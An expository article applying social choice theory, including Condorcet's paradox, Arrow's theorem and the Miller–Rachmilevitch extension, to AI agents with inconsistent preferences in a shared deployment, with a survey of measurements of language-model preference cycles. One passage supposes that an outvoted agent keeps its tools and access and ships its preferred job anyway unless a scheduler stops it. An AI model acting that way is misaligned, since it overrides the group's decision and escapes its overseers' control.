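# Collective decisions among AI agents with inconsistent preferences in a shared deployment

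## What does it mean for agents with inconsistent preferences to decide together?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. The Marquis de Condorcet worked on the problem in the 1780s, with juries and elections in mind, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern mathematical form in 1951. Both were thinking of people, but the mathematics applies to any voters that can compare options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, observe that those voters need not be human. They can be AI agents, which are systems that choose actions and are now usually language models with access to tools such as a code editor. Several agents often work in one shared deployment, an environment where they use the same computers and budget and where the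 result of any agent's work affects all the others.

For example, three agents might maintain a piece of software and share 100 accelerator hours (time on the specialised chips that run large AI workloads). They can start one of three jobs now: run the full set of tests (T), refactor the code by reorganising it without changing what it does (R), or ship a new feature (S). The agents disagree with one another, and some may also contradict themselves.

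Here, "Agent 1 prefers T to R" means only that Agent 1 picks T when choosing between the two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the word in the same way, to describe a model that behaves as if it had a preference ordering, without implying anything about its internal mechanism.

### Comparisons, rankings and cycles

An agent's preference relation is the record of all its comparisons. Three options give three pairs to compare: T with R, R with S, and T with S. The relation is complete if the agent has a verdict on every pair, where "equally good" counts as a verdict. Language models may not meet this condition. Many of the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) often answered "equal" or "depends" when the format allowed it, and "depends" is not a verdict. An agent can reach some missing verdicts with more information,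 such as how many bugs the last release contained. It may never reach others, because it has no common scale for tidy code and happy users.

The relation is transitive if an agent that prefers T to R and R to S always prefers T to S. A complete and transitive relation is a ranking, perhaps with ties. An agent that prefers T to R, R to S, and S to T has a cycle. Social choice theorists call any complete set of pairwise comparisons without ties a tournament, whether or not it contains a cycle. Three options allow eight tournaments, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

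An agent with cyclic preferences has no best option, because whichever job it picks, it prefers another. It may also lose resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) presents the classic argument for this, the money pump, using a stamp collector, and the same argument applies to accelerator hours. Suppose the agent holds a slot for T and would give up one hour for any switch it likes. It gives up an hour to swap T for S, another to swap S for R, and a third to swap R for T. It then holds T again, with three fewer hours. The argument assumes that the agent will keep trading however often it has gone round the cycle. Critics dispute this, and an agent that remembers its earlier swaps might well stop.

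### A consistent group can still go in circles

A profile is a list of preference relations, one for each agent. A collective choice rule takes a profile and returns either a group preference over all the options or just a group choice. A group that only has to decide which job to start, for example, doesn't need a full ranking.

The best-known rule compares options two at a time. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) defines the majority margin of one option over another as the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. An option with a positive margin over every other option is a Condorcet winner. Suppose Agent 1 ranks T over R over S, Agent 2 ranks R over T over S, and Agent 3 ranks S over T over R. T beats both R and S by two votes to one, so T is the Condorcet winner, even though only one agent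 ranks it first.

Now let Agent 2 swap its two lower options, so that it ranks R over S over T. Nothing else changes.

| Comparison | Agent 1 (T, R, S) | Agent 2 (R, S, T) | Agent 3 (S, T, R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T against R | T | R | T | T, margin 1 |
| R against S | R | R | S | R, margin 1 |
| S against T | T | S | S | S, margin 1 |

The majority now prefers T to R, R to S, and S to T. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox, and it arises even though each agent's own ranking is consistent. There is no Condorcet winner, so if the group decides by a series of two-way votes, the order of the votes determines the result. If T meets R first and the winner meets S, the agents ship the feature. If R meets S first, they run the tests. If S meets T first, they refactor. In a deployment, a scheduling script may set the order without anyone having realized that it could decide the outcome.

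How often a group has no Condorcet winner depends a good deal on its size. Ding and colleagues counted elections without one in four collections of real ballots. In two collections of mostly small polls, averaging about 9 and 27 voters, they found 205 among 974 elections (roughly a fifth) and 6,050 among 22,477 (roughly a quarter). In two collections of political elections with tens of thousands of voters each, they found 1 among 364 and 2 among 458. Ties explain some of the difference, because an even split between two options is common among eight voters and rare among 40,000. Groups of AI agents are currently closer in size to the small polls.

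### Arrow's theorem and the assumption inside it

One might hope that a cleverer rule than pairwise majority avoids the trouble. Arrow asked what any rule could achieve, and began from five requirements, which look modest when applied to the three agents:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result whatever rankings the agents turn out to have.
- Weak Pareto: if all three agents prefer T to S, the group prefers T to S.
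- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of T and R depends only on how the agents compare T with R, so a change of mind about S cannot affect it.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single agent whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others prefer.
- Transitive result: the group preference is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority meets the first four and fails the last, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. Each agent gives two points to its first option, one to its second and none to its third. If two agents rank T over R over S and the third ranks R over S over T, then T and R tie at four points each. If the third agent then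 moves S to the bottom, T leads R by five points to four, even though that agent still ranks R over T.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) gives a reading of the theorem that fits the example well, namely that any rule that meets the first four conditions must produce a cycle for some profile. On this reading, Condorcet's paradox is not specific to majority voting. Relaxing the demand for a ranking slightly does not help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict group preferences must be transitive but indifference need not be, the remaining rules give a veto to every member of some fixed subgroup. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, a group must loosen independence to avoid dictators and vetoes.

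All of this concerns agents whose own preferences are consistent. Arrow's "unrestricted domain" condition requires the rule to handle every list of rankings, but not inconsistent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes the condition as covering "any coherent individual preferences". Arrow regarded completeness and transitivity as part of what makes a preference rational. Whether language models' preferences meet these requirements is an empirical question, and measurements so far have found violations often enough that a designer cannot assume they do.

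Leaving ties aside, three agents with three options can produce 512 profiles, because each agent may have any of eight tournaments. All three agents have a ranking in only 216 of these, so more than half of the possible profiles lie outside Arrow's framework. A majority cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 consistent profiles, about 6 per cent, and in 128 of the full 512, a quarter. Group cycles therefore make up a much larger share of the possible profiles when individual agents can have cyclic preferences. These shares do not predict how often cycles will occur, because real preferences are seldom spread evenly over the possibilities.

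If agents can have inconsistent preferences, there is also a much simpler argument than Arrow's that a transitive group preference can't be guaranteed. Suppose all three agents prefer T to R, R to S, and S to T. Weak Pareto requires the group to share each of these unanimous preferences, so the group's preferences are cyclic too. The argument doesn't need independence or non-dictatorship. Even dictatorship, the only option Arrow's theorem leaves open, produces a cycle if the dictator's preferences are cyclic.

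*A Behavioral Arrow Theorem* (Miller and Rachmilevitch, 2012) proves an extension of Arrow's theorem for agents with inconsistent preferences. Its collective choice rule accepts any complete preference relations, including cyclic ones, and may return a cyclic one.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

So far, "inconsistent" has meant cyclic. Language models can also be inconsistent in two other ways. The three kinds call for different treatment, so it matters which one a given agent has.

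An agent's preferences form a cycle, in the strict sense, when it reliably prefers T to R, R to S, and S to T if asked repeatedly. This can happen when the agent judges different pairs by different standards, even if each judgment is sensible on its own. For example, it might consider reliability when it compares tests with refactoring, code quality when it compares refactoring with the feature, and benefit to users when it compares the feature with tests.

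Random variation means that an agent can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Language models usually draw their output at random from a probability distribution, so an agent may choose T over R in seven runs out of ten and R over T in the other three. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that transitivity is a yes-or-no property of fixed preferences, and applying it to probabilistic choices takes an extra step. The mildest version they use, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if the agent picks T over R at least half the time and R over S at least half the time, it also picks T over S at least half the time.

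Suppose the agent picks T over R in 70 per cent of runs, R over S in 70 per cent, and T over S in 60 per cent. It passes the test, and the ranking T, R, S describes it well. But if it is asked each question once, and the answers are independent, the three answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. A single cyclic ballot is therefore weak evidence that an agent's preferences are cyclic. With more runs, this agent's majority answers settle into a ranking. If it instead picked S over T in 70 per cent of runs, they would settle into a cycle. The same distinction appears in people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes patients with injuries to a region at the front of the brain, whose choices varied from one occasion to the next but did not form cycles.

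The two kinds are not as distinct as this suggests. Imagine an agent that, before each answer, picks one of the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox with equal probability and follows it. It will choose T over R, R over S, and S over T two times in three each. Its long-run frequencies are cyclic, like the majority votes of Condorcet's committee, and more repetition won't remove the cycle, even though every answer came from a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues think many cycles in language models arise in roughly this way, because a model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Song and colleagues test for such mixtures separately. For three options, the condition is that the probability of T over R, plus that of R over S, minus that of T over S, is at most one, and likewise for every other ordering of the options. The agent described above meets this condition,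 since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, but fails weak stochastic transitivity.

The third kind is dependence on wording or order. An agent may choose T when the question reads "T or R?" and R when it reads "R or T?". The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this position bias as strongest when the options are close in quality, which is also when a group is most likely to need a vote. It also reports that words such as "more" or "less" in logically equivalent questions pull a model's answers towards the word used. Song and colleagues varied whether a probability appeared as a fraction or a percentage, and whether the model could see its own earlier choices, because either might shift its preferences.

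Repeating the question does not help here, since an agent that favours whichever option comes first will do so every time. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers removes the effect of position. But if the agent only had a habit of choosing the first option, the result is a tie, and the group learns that this agent has no view. Conitzer and colleagues note that methods for eliciting preferences often assume consistent respondents "up to some random noise". That assumption allows for random variation but not for the other two.

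### How a deployment differs from an election

In Arrow's framework, the options and voters are fixed in advance, and the goal is a single group preference. Even ordinary recurring elections do not fit this directly, because the candidates and voters change each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Arrow's negative conclusion still extends to them, since if there is no good method for voting once, there is presumably none for voting repeatedly.

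The three agents also differ from the model because they will decide again when the current job ends, and what they choose now changes what they can choose then. If the tests take 60 hours, 40 remain, and a refactoring job that needs 50 is no longer possible, whatever the agents prefer. If they refactor first, testing the new code becomes more urgent, so their preferences change too. Researchers have been slow to test repeated decisions like these. According to *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, an earlier comparison of voting methods among language models used only static benchmarks and sincere voters, with no repeated games and nothing at stake. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) comes closer. Its groups of models face a social dilemma repeatedly, with or without elected leaders, and one of the measures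 is how long each group survives.

The agents that vote in a deployment also carry out the decision. After a public election, officials do this, and a citizen who voted the other way has few means of stopping them. Agent 3, outvoted on the feature, still has its tools and its access to the shared hours, so it can start shipping anyway. The vote binds Agent 3 only if a scheduler outside its control rejects the job or if Agent 3 complies despite its preference.

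## How inconsistent are the preferences of current AI models?

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by making it choose between the two options in every pair from a list. Chawla and colleagues used lists of 50 items, which give 1,225 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, and repeated every combination. They also labelled the options with random letters so that a habit of answering "A" would not bias the result. A pair's win rate is the share of runs in which the model picked one item over the other.

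### From answers to a measure of inconsistency

The simplest measure is the share of triples that form a cycle, which has to be compared with the share that guessing would produce. A model that chose at random would have cycles in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles. Some studies look only at chains, where the model picks a over b and b over c, and check whether it also picks a over c. A model choosing at random would fail that check half the time. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, ran this check on three models that judged long answers to questions. GPT-4o failed it in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3 per cent. All three are old models by now, but even they failed far less often than they would have by guessing.

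A count of cycles treats a preference of 51 per cent like one of 99 per cent. Strong stochastic transitivity uses the rates themselves. It requires that if an agent picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, it must pick i over k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Suppose Agent 1 picks T over R in 70 per cent of runs and R over S in 60 per cent. It should then pick T over S in at least 70 per cent. If it does so in only 30 per cent, the shortfall, called the deficit, is 0.4. An agent can have a deficit without having a cycle, as in the earlier example with rates of 70, 70 and 60 per cent, where the last rate is 0.1 too low.

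The condition follows from a single noisy ranking. In such a ranking, each job has a fixed score. Whenever a question comes up, the agent adds an independent random error to each score and picks the job with the higher total. The gap in score between T and S is the gap between T and R plus the gap between R and S, so it is at least as wide as either, and the wider the gap, the more often the agent picks the higher-scoring job. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common version, the odds also multiply, so odds of 7 to 3 for T over R and 3 to 2 for R over S give 7 to 2 for T over S, or about 78 per cent. An agent that has the first two preferences but picks T over S in 30 per cent of runs cannot have a single noisy ranking, whatever the distribution of the errors.

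### Noise around one ranking

The standard way to describe a model's preferences is nonetheless as a single noisy ranking. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Mazeika and colleagues took this approach in 2025. They collected choices between 500 written outcomes from 23 models, fitted one set of utility scores to each model, and treated whatever the scores did not explain as random variation. The scores fitted larger models better, and the fit held across translation into seven languages and changes of phrasing and labels.

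Newer models also fit this description. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports the same kind of test on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, using choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent and a minimum of 88.9 per cent.

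That still leaves room for cycles. Suppose a ranking mispredicts one in twenty of a model's pairwise choices, at random. Just under 5 per cent of three-option sets would then be cyclic, and if three agents err independently, at least one of them would have cyclic preferences in about one in seven decisions among three options. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to fall between options that the model values almost equally, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking produces another ranking rather than a cycle.

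Accuracy also tells us how much a ranking explains, and not whether the rest is noise. Chawla and colleagues tested the second point directly. They questioned seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier;
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine experiment;
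- which of two US cities has more inhabitants;
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

For each model and task, the researchers fitted the best single-ranking description they could find, allowing any relationship in which the win rate rises with the gap between two items. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it and compared their average deficit with the real one. The real deficit was significantly larger in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

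Pooling answers from several wordings and orders could create such patterns by itself, so the team repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained in every one. On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from about 0.03 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B, which means that win rates fell short by three to nine percentage points more than noise would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.0002, too small to notice in a deployment.

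### A compromise between several rankings

If noise alone does not explain the inconsistency, the model may be working from more than one ranking. An agent would produce exactly the rates in the example above (0.7, 0.6 and 0.3) if it followed the ranking T, R, S in 30 per cent of runs, R, S, T in another 30 per cent, and S, T, R in the remaining 40 per cent.

Chawla and colleagues turned this into a statistical model, a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the mixture first draws one ranking at random, with probabilities set by the rankings' weights. It then picks an option either by coin toss, to allow for questions on which a language model has no view, or by the Bradley–Terry rule, using that ranking's scores. The fitting procedure estimates the rankings and their weights from the answers.

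To summarise the weights, the team calculated an effective number of rankings (the exponential of the weights' entropy), which equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The human answers in the Moral Machine data split into three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent. Their effective number is 2.57 rather than 3 because the smallest has little weight. People in the largest group tended to save children and pregnant women, and those in the next largest, doctors, executives and others of high status.

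| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

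*Effective number of rankings per model and task. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge reliably.*

The factual columns are evidence against reading the moral column as a count of value systems, with one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. City populations have one correct order, so a model with 4.86 rankings of them does not have almost five views about what a population is. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth largest city in the US, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, a persistent error about particular items. A low number may also reflect ignorance, since they suspect that models with no knowledge of half-lives fall back on a single uninformative order.

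The figure of 4.89 is also just below the mixture's maximum of five. In tests on artificial answers generated from known rankings, the procedure recovered up to four rankings faithfully but did worse with five. It is safer to conclude that DeepSeek-R1 14B is highly divided on moral dilemmas than that it has five separable rankings.

A better test is whether the mixture predicts held-out answers. It usually did so at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. On jokes and populations the gain was small or absent, even though several models have many effective rankings in those columns. Gemma 4 31B has exactly one effective ranking on moral dilemmas but still violated strong stochastic transitivity there more than noise allows, so something other than a mixture must cause those violations. Chawla and colleagues mention that errors may be correlated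 between items, which their method cannot distinguish from several rankings, and that a model may compare items along more than one dimension.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is stronger evidence against the mixture. The researchers showed five models pairs of short stories, each about the violation of a moral principle such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. The stories came in six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. A single ranking fitted 60 per cent of the sets, meaning that the model followed it at least half the time on every pair. A mixture of rankings fitted only 22 per cent. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models. A single ranking fitted 10 of its 12 sets, and in six of those it followed the ranking at least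 nine times in ten.

The two studies may disagree because of averaging. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity levels and orders, the answers of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Gemini's averaged answers fitted a mixture although none of its 12 sets did. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking fitted the answers within fixed wordings and orders, but they fitted the mixture to answers pooled across wordings and orders. Some of the rankings they recovered could therefore reflect the model's habits under different wordings or orders.

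### Order, menus and context

Models' economic choices appear much more consistent than their moral ones. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For eleven of the models, between 95.7 and 100 per cent of preference chains were transitive: a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. The figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku was 85.7 per cent, which the paper's summary of the range omits. Options described by two numbers are probably easier to rank consistently than the options in a moral dilemma or a choice between testing and refactoring.

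They also averaged over the two orders before looking for violations, which removed position bias from the measured preferences. Most of the models had this bias. When offered two identical portfolios, an unbiased model would split its choices evenly between the labels, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B picked the same label almost every time. Only two of the twelve models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, came near an even split. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm when the portfolios are the same. It can do harm in a vote, because an agent that is indifferent between two jobs still casts a full vote for one of them, and if every agent sees the same order, they may all vote for the same job.

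Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other in all twelve models, though it should have had no effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score on this test corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. This violates a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which, unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, restricts the choices of a single agent. In the software example, adding a hopeless fourth job to the list might change how strongly an agent prefers tests to refactoring, or even reverse the preference if the agent is nearly indifferent.

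In moral choices, order could change the ranking itself. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and severity level, and the ranking, or the list of violations where there was no ranking, differed in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the principle ranked first in one order was second to last in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in three of its six comparisons. Both this study and the economic one took the model's first word as its answer, with no reasoning beforehand. Agents in a deployment normally reason before they choose, which might make them more consistent. This isn't guaranteed, since DeepSeek-R1 14B, the most divided model on the moral dilemmas, is a reasoning model.

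A model's preferences also vary with the task in which the question comes up, and asking in both orders does not correct for this. Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same pairwise questions either on their own or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. When the models compared 15 countries on traits such as democracy or "better vibes", the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the comparisons between two contexts. In a separate exercise with 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another (for example, how many lives in one region equal one life in another) shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question and changing the sampling temperature had far smaller effects. Three agents built on one model may therefore vote differently just because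 one is fixing bugs and another is writing release notes.

The principles a model accepts also don't reliably predict its choices in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models whether they accepted a principle, then gave them concrete cases where it applied. GPT-4.1's answer probabilities differed between the two by 0.37 on average. The models are old and the cases were hypothetical, but the result is a reason to ask agents about the actual jobs rather than whether they value reliability.

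### Are stronger models more consistent?

The widest comparison, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), covers 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between two questions or two pieces of work, then had to start on the one it chose, so its choices had consequences, unlike those in most earlier studies. When choosing between questions, more capable models tended to have fewer preference cycles (the correlation between cycle frequency and a general capability index was −0.67).

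Position bias accounts for part of this. The experiment put the two options in random order, so a model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing at random, and will have cycles in about a quarter of triples even if it has no cyclic preference. Without the six most biased models, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For pieces of work drawn from 44 occupations, a similar exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

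Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all models, because they consider a model with cyclic preferences incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for describing a model, but the cause matters to someone designing a vote, because presenting each pair of options in both orders removes the cycles that come from position bias and leaves the others.

Stronger models may be more sensitive to context, even though they seem to have fewer preference cycles. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least, with 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but it would make sense if stronger models were more consistent within one task and also better at detecting that the task has changed.

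There appear to be no published measurements of the strongest models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. If the downward trend in preference cycles continues, they should have fewer cycles than any model tested so far. How they respond to order, menus and context is an open question.

### Why choices do not reveal the motives behind them

Repeated trials help show whether a cycle comes from noise, but it is much harder to infer from a stable pattern of choices whether conflicting motives produced it.

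Suppose an agent's three motives are the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox. If the agent draws one ranking at random for each answer, it makes each of the cyclic choices (T over R, R over S and S over T) only two times in three. If it instead follows the majority of the rankings, it makes all three choices every time. The majority-following agent would fail the mixture test that Wasson and colleagues used, even though it also combines three consistent rankings. Their result is therefore evidence against a model acting on one randomly chosen motive at a time, but it doesn't rule out that a model combines its motives in some other way.

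*Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) examines how much such compromises can explain. In its model, a decision maker holds several rankings at once, each with a weight, and a fixed rule turns the weights into a choice from every possible menu. The rule must treat all options alike, respond continuously to the weights, and be monotonic. For example, suppose two thirds of the weight is on the ranking T, R, S (from best to worst) and one third is on S, R, T, and the rule chooses R. If half of the smaller share then moves to the ranking R, S, T, the only change is that R rises above S, so a monotonic rule must still choose R. Monotonicity here is a condition on how one agent combines its own motives, not on how several agents vote.

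Green and Hojman proved that almost every monotonic rule for combining weighted rankings can produce any pattern of choice, given suitable weights. These patterns include cycles and cases where an option loses every two-way comparison but wins from the full menu. The proof starts with equal weights on all rankings, so that all options tie on every menu. Under almost any rule, small changes to the weights can then break each tie in either direction, independently of the others. With three options, there are five ties to break, one in each of the three pairs and two in the full menu. There are six possible rankings, and their weights must add up to one, so exactly five weights are free to vary. The exceptions include the Borda count, which never picks an option from a menu of three if that option loses both of its two-way comparisons.

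As the paper notes, choice data alone can never refute this model of conflicting motives, because the model fits every pattern of choices. An agent's cycle is therefore not evidence that it is balancing several good reasons. Even if the agent has such motives, its choices don't identify them. Green and Hojman's earlier *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (2007) found that several sets of motives generally fit the same choices, so it puts bounds on how well a choice serves the decision maker instead of calculating a single value.

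Researchers can learn more from an agent's choices if they know something about how many motives it has. With three options, two motives cannot produce a cycle under any monotonic rule. The rule follows both motives when they agree and the heavier one when they disagree, so every two-way choice matches the heavier motive's ranking. If conflicting motives explain why an agent reliably prefers T to R, R to S and S to T, it must therefore have at least three of them. Researchers need evidence beyond the choices to tell whether conflicting motives are the explanation. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking at the topics that come up in a model's written reasoning and at the activations inside the network.

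## If each agent becomes more consistent, does the group?

A developer who finds that an agent's preferences form a cycle may want to remove the cycle, perhaps by showing the agent its three answers and asking it to revise them. This can make the group's decisions less consistent, as in the case that opens Miller and Rachmilevitch's extension of Arrow's theorem.

Their example applies directly to the choice between running the tests (T), refactoring (R) and shipping the feature (S). Agent 1 ranks T over R over S, and Agent 2 ranks S over T over R. Agent 3's preferences form a cycle, because it prefers T to S, S to R, and R to T. Even so, majority voting produces the ranking T over S over R. If Agent 3 then notices its contradiction, keeps its preference for R over T and reverses the other two, it ranks R over S over T.

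| Comparison | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 before | Majority before | Agent 3 after | Majority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T against R | T | T | R | T | R | T |
| R against S | R | S | S | S | R | R |
| S against T | T | S | T | T | S | S |

All three agents now have rankings, but the majority prefers T to R, R to S, and S to T. This cycle needs two votes for each of its three preferences, six in all. Agents 1 and 2 already supplied four. Agent 3's old cycle ran in the opposite direction, so it opposed all three preferences. Its new ranking supplies the two missing votes.

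Before the correction, T won whatever the order of the votes. Now the order matters, so someone who wants the feature shipped could help Agent 3 correct its mistake and then put T against R first. Miller and Rachmilevitch note this risk of manipulation, and add that a group may become easier to exploit with a money pump as its members become harder to exploit. The published version of their paper, *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* (2024), applies the argument to appellate courts, where making individual judges more consistent could make the court less consistent.

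### What it means to be more consistent

To find out whether a better rule would avoid the problem, one first needs a way to compare preference relations by how consistent they are. Miller and Rachmilevitch use what they call a rationality measure. This is any relation "at least as rational as" that meets three conditions:

- Every preference relation is at least as rational as itself.
- Only a ranking can be at least as rational as a ranking.
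- Every ranking is at least as rational as every preference relation that is not transitive.

Rankings therefore always count as more consistent than other preference relations, but the conditions don't determine how to compare two relations that aren't rankings. The simplest measure has two grades, one for rankings and one for all other relations. A finer measure also separates agents that are inconsistent only about ties (indifferent between T and R and between R and S, yet preferring T to S) from agents with a full cycle.

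Monotonicity in rationality requires that if every agent's new preference relation is at least as rational as its old one, the group's is too. Pairwise majority violates this requirement in the example, where the group goes from a ranking to a cycle when one agent becomes more rational and the other two stay the same. Support monotonicity is a separate property, which requires that a winning option never lose because some agents rank it higher than before.

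The theorem covers collective choice rules that accept cyclic preferences as well as rankings. With three or more options, no such rule satisfies all four of monotonicity in rationality, weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship. This holds for every rationality measure, so grading the inconsistent relations differently does not avoid the result.

Arrow instead required that consistent agents always produce a consistent group. Neither this requirement nor monotonicity in rationality implies the other. For example, a rule that returned the same cycle whatever the agents preferred would satisfy monotonicity in rationality, because the group could never become less consistent, but it would never produce the consistent group Arrow required. However, no rule that meets weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship can satisfy either requirement.

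### Why no rule gives the guarantee

Proofs of Arrow's theorem rely on the group preference being transitive. Miller and Rachmilevitch can't assume this, so they derive it indirectly. They construct a profile with agents whose preferences are cyclic, but where the group must still have a ranking. Then they make those agents consistent. By monotonicity in rationality, the group must still have a ranking after this change.

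A set of agents is decisive for T over R if the group prefers T to R whenever every agent in the set does and all the others prefer R to T. Suppose Agent 1 alone is decisive for T over R and ranks T over R over S. Agents 2 and 3 both have cyclic preferences, preferring R to T, T to S, and S to R. The group prefers T to R because Agent 1 is decisive, and T to S because every agent does. Since T is above both other jobs, the group has a ranking however it compares R and S.

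If rankings that put R first replace the two cycles, the agents become more consistent, so the group must still have a ranking. It prefers T to R, again because of Agent 1, and R to S, because everyone does, so it must prefer T to S. This holds however Agents 2 and 3 compare T with S, so by independence the group prefers T to S whenever Agent 1 does. Similar steps extend Agent 1's power to every pair of options, which makes it a dictator. The same reasoning shows that any set of agents that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair.

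Weak Pareto makes the three agents together decisive, so there must be a smallest decisive set. It can't have a single member, because that agent would be a dictator. Suppose it consists of Agents 1 and 2 (the other cases work the same way). In the profile at the end of the example, Agent 1 ranks T over R over S, Agent 2 ranks S over T over R, and Agent 3 ranks R over S over T. Assume for now that the group has a ranking for this profile. It prefers T to R, because Agents 1 and 2 do. Only Agent 2 prefers S to R, and it is not decisive alone, so the group ranks R at least as high as S. The group must therefore prefer T to S. But only Agent 1 has that preference, so Agent 1 is decisive alone, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive set has two members.

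It remains to show that the group does have a ranking on that profile. If it did not, monotonicity in rationality would rule out a ranking on any less consistent profile as well. Consider three of these:

- Agents 1 and 3 share a cycle and Agent 2 has the opposite one. Agent 2 can't impose any of its preferences alone. The group can't be indifferent about every pair either, because a three-way tie counts as a ranking. So it sides with Agents 1 and 3 on at least one pair, which makes those two decisive for every pair.
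- Agents 2 and 3 share a cycle and Agent 1 has the opposite one. By the same argument, Agents 2 and 3 are decisive for every pair.
- Agents 1 and 2 have opposite cycles and Agent 3 has its ranking, R over S over T. On each pair, either Agent 1 or Agent 2 agrees with Agent 3, so the group follows Agent 3 throughout. That gives it a ranking after all, which is the contradiction the proof needs.

### Giving up one condition

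Miller and Rachmilevitch also show that every condition is needed, by describing four rules that each break exactly one:

- Pairwise majority breaks monotonicity in rationality.
- A rule that always copies the same agent breaks non-dictatorship.
- A rule that declares all options tied, whatever the agents prefer, breaks weak Pareto.
- A rule that copies Agent 1 when Agents 1 and 2 both have rankings, and otherwise copies Agent 2, breaks independence. Whether the group follows Agent 1 or Agent 2 on T against R can depend on whether their preferences about S complete a cycle.

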